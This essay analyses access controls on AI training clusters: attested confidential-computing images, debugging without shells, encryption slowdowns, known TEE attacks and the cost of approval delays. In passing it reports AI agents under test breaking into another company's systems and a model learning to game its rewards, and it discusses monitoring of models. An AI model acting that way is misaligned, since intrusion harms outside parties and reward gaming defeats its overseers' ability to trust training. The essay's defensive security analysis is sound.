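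One solution is to build the image without anything that lets a person run commands, such as an SSH server, a notebook or the Ray dashboard, and to block package installation after start-up. The software inside also has to refuse `kubectl exec`, because those requests come from the Kubernetes control plane, which the host's operator may control. The measurement has to cover the training code too. If the machine downloads its code after starting, a verifier can approve the image without knowing what it will run.

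The alternative is to allow shells but record them in the attestation evidence. Intel's report includes four run-time registers, which start at zero. Software inside the machine can't set a register directly but can extend it:

R_new = SHA384(R_old ‖ x)

Here x is a hash of the new event, SHA384 is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. A login program could extend a register with the researcher's name and request number before it opened the shell. The researcher could add more events afterwards but could not return the register to its old value. The verifier would recompute the register's value from the list of logins and check that it matches. Intel expects teams to use the registers mainly to measure the operating system as it starts, so recording logins would be an additional use.

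AMD's attestation report has no such register, but the firmware distinguishes four privilege levels inside a virtual machine. A program can't get a report marked with a higher privilege than its own. A small logging program at the highest level could therefore keep the list of logins and attest to it, as long as shells ran at a lower level.

Both versions depend on the login program to record each login, so an intruder who runs commands through a flaw in the training software leaves no entry. The verifier also has to ask for new reports regularly and treat a missing one as a failure, since someone with root could stop the program that requests them. Like other session records, the log comes too late to prevent theft, since the researcher may already have copied the checkpoint key from memory. But the team can use it to identify the checkpoints saved before the first login.

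### Debugging without the debug bit

| Approach | What the researcher can see | What the verifier can still rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate debug and production images | Everything on a machine without the real weights | The production machines' full protection | The fault may not appear on the debug machine |
| Diagnostics built into the production image | Only what the built-in tools return | Full protection, except for what the tools return | Questions nobody planned for |
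| Replay in debug mode without secrets | Everything about one failed step, with substitute weights and data | The production machines' full protection | Faults that depend on the real weights |
| Shell recorded in the evidence | Everything, including the weights | That no recorded login came before the first entry | Doesn't stop theft |

A team that keeps separate production and debug images can use different keys for each. The verifier releases the real checkpoint key only to the production image with debugging off, while the debug image gets random weights and made-up text. AMD's firmware can enforce part of this by comparing the image's measurement and policy at launch with expected values signed by the owner. Software inside the machine can also ask for a key that depends on the policy. If the team encrypts the disk of cached checkpoints with that key, an engineer can't read them by restarting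 the production image in debug mode, because the image then gets a different key.

Of these approaches, only diagnostics built into the image work on a live hang without giving anyone a shell. In the eight-rank example, a small program could collect the call stacks from each process's signal handler, sign them and send them out. The signing key would be new for each machine, with its hash in the attestation report, so the researcher would know that the stacks came from approved software on that node. The verifier can review in advance what the program can reveal, because it is part of the measured image. But collecting any other information means building and approving a new image and restarting the job, which ends the hang. The program should also encrypt the stacks for the people who need them, because they can reveal details of the training method.

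Replay on a debug-mode machine has the same limits as any replay with random weights, but attestation keeps the real weights off that machine more reliably, because the verifier won't send them there even if someone asks. Replay works well for GPU profiling. The time a calculation takes usually depends on its size and hardly at all on the values of the weights, so a profile made in devtools mode with random weights should be close to the real one. The profile won't explain why a particular production GPU is slow.

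Reproducing a loss spike requires the real weights. To debug one, the team could write an image that reruns the failed step and reports only the size of each layer's gradient, have a colleague review it, and run it in production mode. If they then had another question, they would have to repeat the process.

### How many GPUs, and how much slower?

Hardware support is a bigger obstacle for training than for running finished models. In August 2025, NVIDIA offered two arrangements:

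| Mode | GPUs per virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper and Blackwell | One | Not supported | In devtools mode |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper only | Eight, with four switches | Unencrypted | NVIDIA's Nsight tools not supported |

NVIDIA called the one-GPU limit temporary. Version 7.1 of its *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, from April 2026, lists Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU and multi-GPU modes. NVIDIA has also extended the protection to Kubernetes with a system that runs containers inside protected machines. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the system's first general release covered single H100 and H200 GPUs and groups of H100s in Protected PCIe mode.

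Encrypting the traffic between GPUs can make training many times slower. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured training on four GPUs protected by trusted execution environments (TEEs), with every message between GPUs encrypted and checked. On average, each iteration took 8.68 times as long as it did without protection. For GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it took 41.6 times as long.

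Most of the slowdown comes from the number of messages. In a common form of AllReduce, n GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring in 2(n − 1) steps, and both sender and receiver do cryptographic work at each step. Four GPUs need 6 steps and eight need 14. PyTorch also divides the gradients into groups, of about 25 MB by default. GPT-2-XL's gradients take up about 6 GB at four bytes each, so one iteration on four GPUs would need about 240 groups and 1,440 encrypted steps. Larger groups reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times. At that ratio, a 54-day run like Llama 3's would take 164 days, although a test on four GPUs doesn't reliably predict the slowdown of a job on thousands.

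Protected PCIe mode avoids this overhead within a node by leaving the links between GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes give no overall figure for training in this mode, but they list a slowdown of up to 10% with one version of NCCL, which a later version fixed. Between nodes, neither mode supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read GPU memory directly. Gradients, which a large job sends between nodes at every step, have to pass through the bounce buffer and the node's ordinary memory instead. Teams that train on many nodes would probably notice this more than any other restriction.

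Long runs may also have to stop because each encrypted transfer between the virtual machine and the GPU uses up one of a limited supply of numbers. When the numbers run out, transfers fail and the program crashes. Protected PCIe mode can't replace the encryption keys during a run, so the operator has to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one.

Telemetry also becomes somewhat less accurate. In the August 2025 release, neither mode supported CUDA's standard function for timing work on the GPU. Flight Recorder's lists would still identify a missing rank, since that depends on the order of operations, but tools that compare how long each rank spent in an exchange might need another way to measure it.

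### Known attacks

Researchers have broken these protections before. Intel and Microsoft reviewed TDX together, focusing on new features in version 1.5, and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them let an attacker either forge a protected machine's attestation data or take over the TDX software completely. Forged data could make a debuggable machine look like a production one, so a verifier should also check version numbers and refuse machines with outdated firmware. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, which makes it harder for a machine with old firmware to pass as an updated one.

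An attacker can also learn about a protected machine without reading its memory, for example from its power use or from changes in the encrypted data. AMD's guest policy lets the owner require protection against both. Profiling creates a similar risk because it measures this sort of activity. Intel includes the performance-monitoring setting in the attestation report, so the owner's verifier can check it.

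Physical access to the server gives an attacker another way in. AMD's attestation report includes a field confirming that the firmware has checked for memory addresses that secretly map to the same location, which could let an attacker bypass the memory protection. The unencrypted links in Protected PCIe mode could also expose data to someone able to tap the hardware. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a cloud administrator working from a terminal than against one who can open the server.

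## What do these restrictions cost in research speed?

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs can slow every step of training, but most access controls don't affect the training program. They slow research when a job fails, when a researcher wants to explore a model, and while engineers build the tools that replace logins. The wait for an approval is the easiest of these delays to calculate and probably one of the smallest.

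### Idle GPUs during an approval

If a job can't continue until someone logs in, all its GPUs sit idle while that person waits for access. The share of a run lost this way is roughly

L = f × s × w / 24

where f is the number of failures per day, s is the share of failures that need a login, and w is the wait in hours. Meta's Llama 3 run had about 7.8 unexpected stops a day. If 10% of them had needed a login and each approval had taken 15 minutes, the loss would have been

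7.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 / 24 = 0.0081

or about 0.8% of the run, which is 10.5 hours over 54 days. The 10% is a guess, because Meta hasn't said how often its engineers logged in.

| Failures that need a login | 5-minute wait | 15-minute wait | 1-hour wait | 8-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% | 26% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 10% | 78% |

The formula overstates the largest losses, because an idle job can't fail again. Dividing L by 1 + L corrects for this and turns 78% into 44%.

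The 1% row is closest to Meta's account, since three significant manual interventions in 419 unexpected stops is 0.7%. Teams on new clusters probably need more logins, but small clusters fail less often. The 504-GPU cluster described earlier had 17 failures in 55 days. If every failure had needed a login and a 15-minute wait, the waits would have taken up about 0.3% of that time.

GPU rental prices vary with the contract and the type of GPU, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a 15-minute wait on 16,000 GPUs costs $12,000. Over a $62 million run, 42 such waits cost about $500,000. If the only approver is asleep and the wait lasts eight hours, it costs $384,000. A laboratory can therefore easily justify paying someone to approve requests at night.

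A job can avoid most of the idle time by saving its call stacks and restarting on spare nodes, so the researcher can examine the suspect node later. Only eight GPUs are idle during the wait, which costs $6 instead of $12,000. This doesn't work if the fault stops the job again after every restart.

### Slower diagnosis

The same formula gives the time lost to weaker tools if w is the extra time that diagnosis takes. Suppose that narrow tools fail on one in ten of the faults that used to need a login, and that each of these takes four hours longer to solve. The loss is 7.8 × 0.01 × 4 / 24, or 1.3% of the run. About four hard faults would then waste more GPU time than all 42 approvals. A quick route to a full shell for the hard faults is therefore more important than saving a few minutes on every request.

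Approval also takes little time compared with diagnosis. Before Ant Group had its automatic tool, a hang took 47 hours to diagnose on average, so a 15-minute wait for approval would have added about 0.5%.

### Engineers and spare machines

Building the replacements takes skilled people away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

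If all 150 engineers had spent 12 weeks on this, that would be 1,800 engineer-weeks, or roughly 35 years of one person's work. Only part of the work went into controlling access to clusters. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it also replaced old infrastructure and shared services.

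Similarly, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure, according to an unnamed source cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told the Black Hat security conference that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to detect and prevent more incidents like the one in July.

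These were emergency projects, and upkeep takes less work. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5–10% its policy had anticipated. That share covers security for the whole company, including laptops and offices.

Setting aside machines for debugging also takes up capacity, and a larger share of it on small clusters. Eight quarantined nodes are 0.4% of a 2,000-node cluster but 13% of a 63-node one. Google says that small isolated groups of machines have a negligible effect on efficiency in its data centres, but that several large groups might not. A small laboratory could use its spare nodes for debugging, as long as it can do without them when other machines fail.

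### Approvers' time, for people and for agents

Twenty requests a day at five minutes each take an approver 100 minutes. The real total is higher because the approver also has to stop other work and look up each job. Google reduces this work by letting safe commands run without approval, which it calls "critical to minimizing operational toil" (toil is repetitive manual work). It gives no figure for the time this saves.

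AI agents could greatly increase the number of access requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agents asked for access as often as people do, 20 requests a day would become 82, and approving them would take nearly seven hours. With that many requests, approvers would probably stop reading them.

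Agents already do part of the debugging. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A rule that lets agents run fixed diagnostic commands freely but bars them from opening shells could preserve much of this benefit.

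### Experiments never tried

A researcher exploring a checkpoint loses little time to one approval at the start of the day, but much more if every question needs its own job. If loading the model takes 33 minutes, as it did on average on the 504-GPU cluster, and each question then takes five minutes, a researcher with a live notebook can ask 89 questions in an eight-hour day. A 15-minute approval reduces that to 86. Having to submit each question as a new job and reload the model reduces it to 12.

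Putting several questions into one job would recover some of the lost speed, but not when one question depends on the answer to another. Records of idle GPUs won't show this loss, because researchers don't submit the experiments they decide are too much trouble.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI tightened security on its research clusters after agents it was testing broke into another company's systems in July. In August, it wrote that the engineering work to bring its research environments up to the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

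Separately, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted a large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones on 1 September. Astra is the model that OpenAI judged to have critical hacking ability. OpenAI used the pauses both to improve security and to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended, so the lost time was not due to access controls alone. The Brazilian news report *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (Exame, 2026) describes a second pause, of 11 days, which ended on 1 October.

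The new safeguards also had overlapping causes. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and Astra's hacking ability was another reason for them.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. *Research acceleration* shows that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The data also cover the two-week pause, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from the restrictions.

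The next change is easier to isolate. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis before the change, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

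GPU use fell only slightly, but the loss to research may have been larger. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra for those experiments because they expected to learn more from it than from whatever they ran on the GPUs instead. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power and better coding agents than a year earlier, and the count doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

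Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors. Recording what researchers type would take far less, because OpenAI's system runs detectors on every token a model produces.

Nearly all these measures restrict AI models and the programs around them. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, but it hasn't reported how long its researchers wait for access or how much longer they take to fix a fault. OpenAI's experience shows that a sudden tightening can slow research considerably, but not how much removing shells gradually would slow it.

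### Other statements about speed

Anthropic's best-known statement on the subject, from May 2025, is more optimistic, but it is about code changes. The company said that new rules for these changes had improved its defences "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". The rules required extra reviews for some changes, signed submissions and a named team responsible for critical files. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, which may explain why engineers lost little time. It published no measurements and made no such claim about the rule that employees need a second person's approval to access weights.

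Public complaints from staff tend to be about weak security, not slow approvals. The Indian Express cites five people familiar with OpenAI, who said employees had warned leaders for years that its controls were lax. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Competitive pressure may explain why a laboratory would avoid even a small delay, but none of these people measured any delay.

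Staff also changed OpenAI's internal testing tools to suit their work, and three people said the company didn't always check those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. The earlier freedom probably saved time, and researchers who lose such freedom may notice the loss more than an approval delay.

### Time the restrictions save

Restrictions can also prevent lost work. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. The cause was unrelated to logins, but the loss gives a sense of how much training a bad change to a run can waste. The approval waits in the Llama 3 example total 10.5 hours, so requiring approval would break even on GPU time if it cut the chance of losing three days by about 15 percentage points per run.

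At Google's assumed error rate, a laboratory with 200 people who can log in has an 18% chance of a major accident, so approvals would have to prevent nearly all such accidents to save as much time as they take. With one-hour waits, even preventing every accident wouldn't make up for the delay. Accidents alone are therefore a weak argument for requiring approval for every login, and the case depends more on theft and sabotage. If Tian Keyu's former colleagues are right, the Goku team at ByteDance lost more than two months to sabotage.

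Automatic diagnosis has a much better return. Ant Group's tool cut the diagnosis of slow and hung jobs from hours to minutes. A laboratory would want such a tool even if everyone had shell access, so it shouldn't attribute the whole cost of building one to security.

### How a laboratory could measure the trade-off

The access service already records when a researcher requests a login and when they get it, and the scheduler records when the job stops and restarts. A laboratory can combine these records to calculate how many GPU-hours it lost to each wait, leaving out waits during which the job was running on other nodes. It should also count requests that researchers withdraw or allow to expire, since some were for experiments that nobody ran.

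The laboratory could introduce the rule for half of its teams first and compare their repair times with those of the rest. Comparing repair times before and after a rule change would be less reliable, because the faults change too. A new cluster becomes more stable as engineers learn its problems, and that improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

Even then, one run may not provide enough data. Suppose a run like Llama 3's has 42 faults that need a login, half of them under each rule, and repair times have a standard deviation of two hours. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 37 minutes, so a 15-minute delay would be too small to detect reliably. The laboratory would do better to read the waits directly from its logs.

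Drills could measure the effect of weaker tools. Engineers would put known faults into test jobs, as Meta did to check its diagnosis tool, and give some colleagues a full shell and others only the fixed commands. Each person should use both sets of tools, on different faults, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. Some faults should be ones the designers of the fixed commands have never seen, because testing only familiar faults would make those commands look better than they are.
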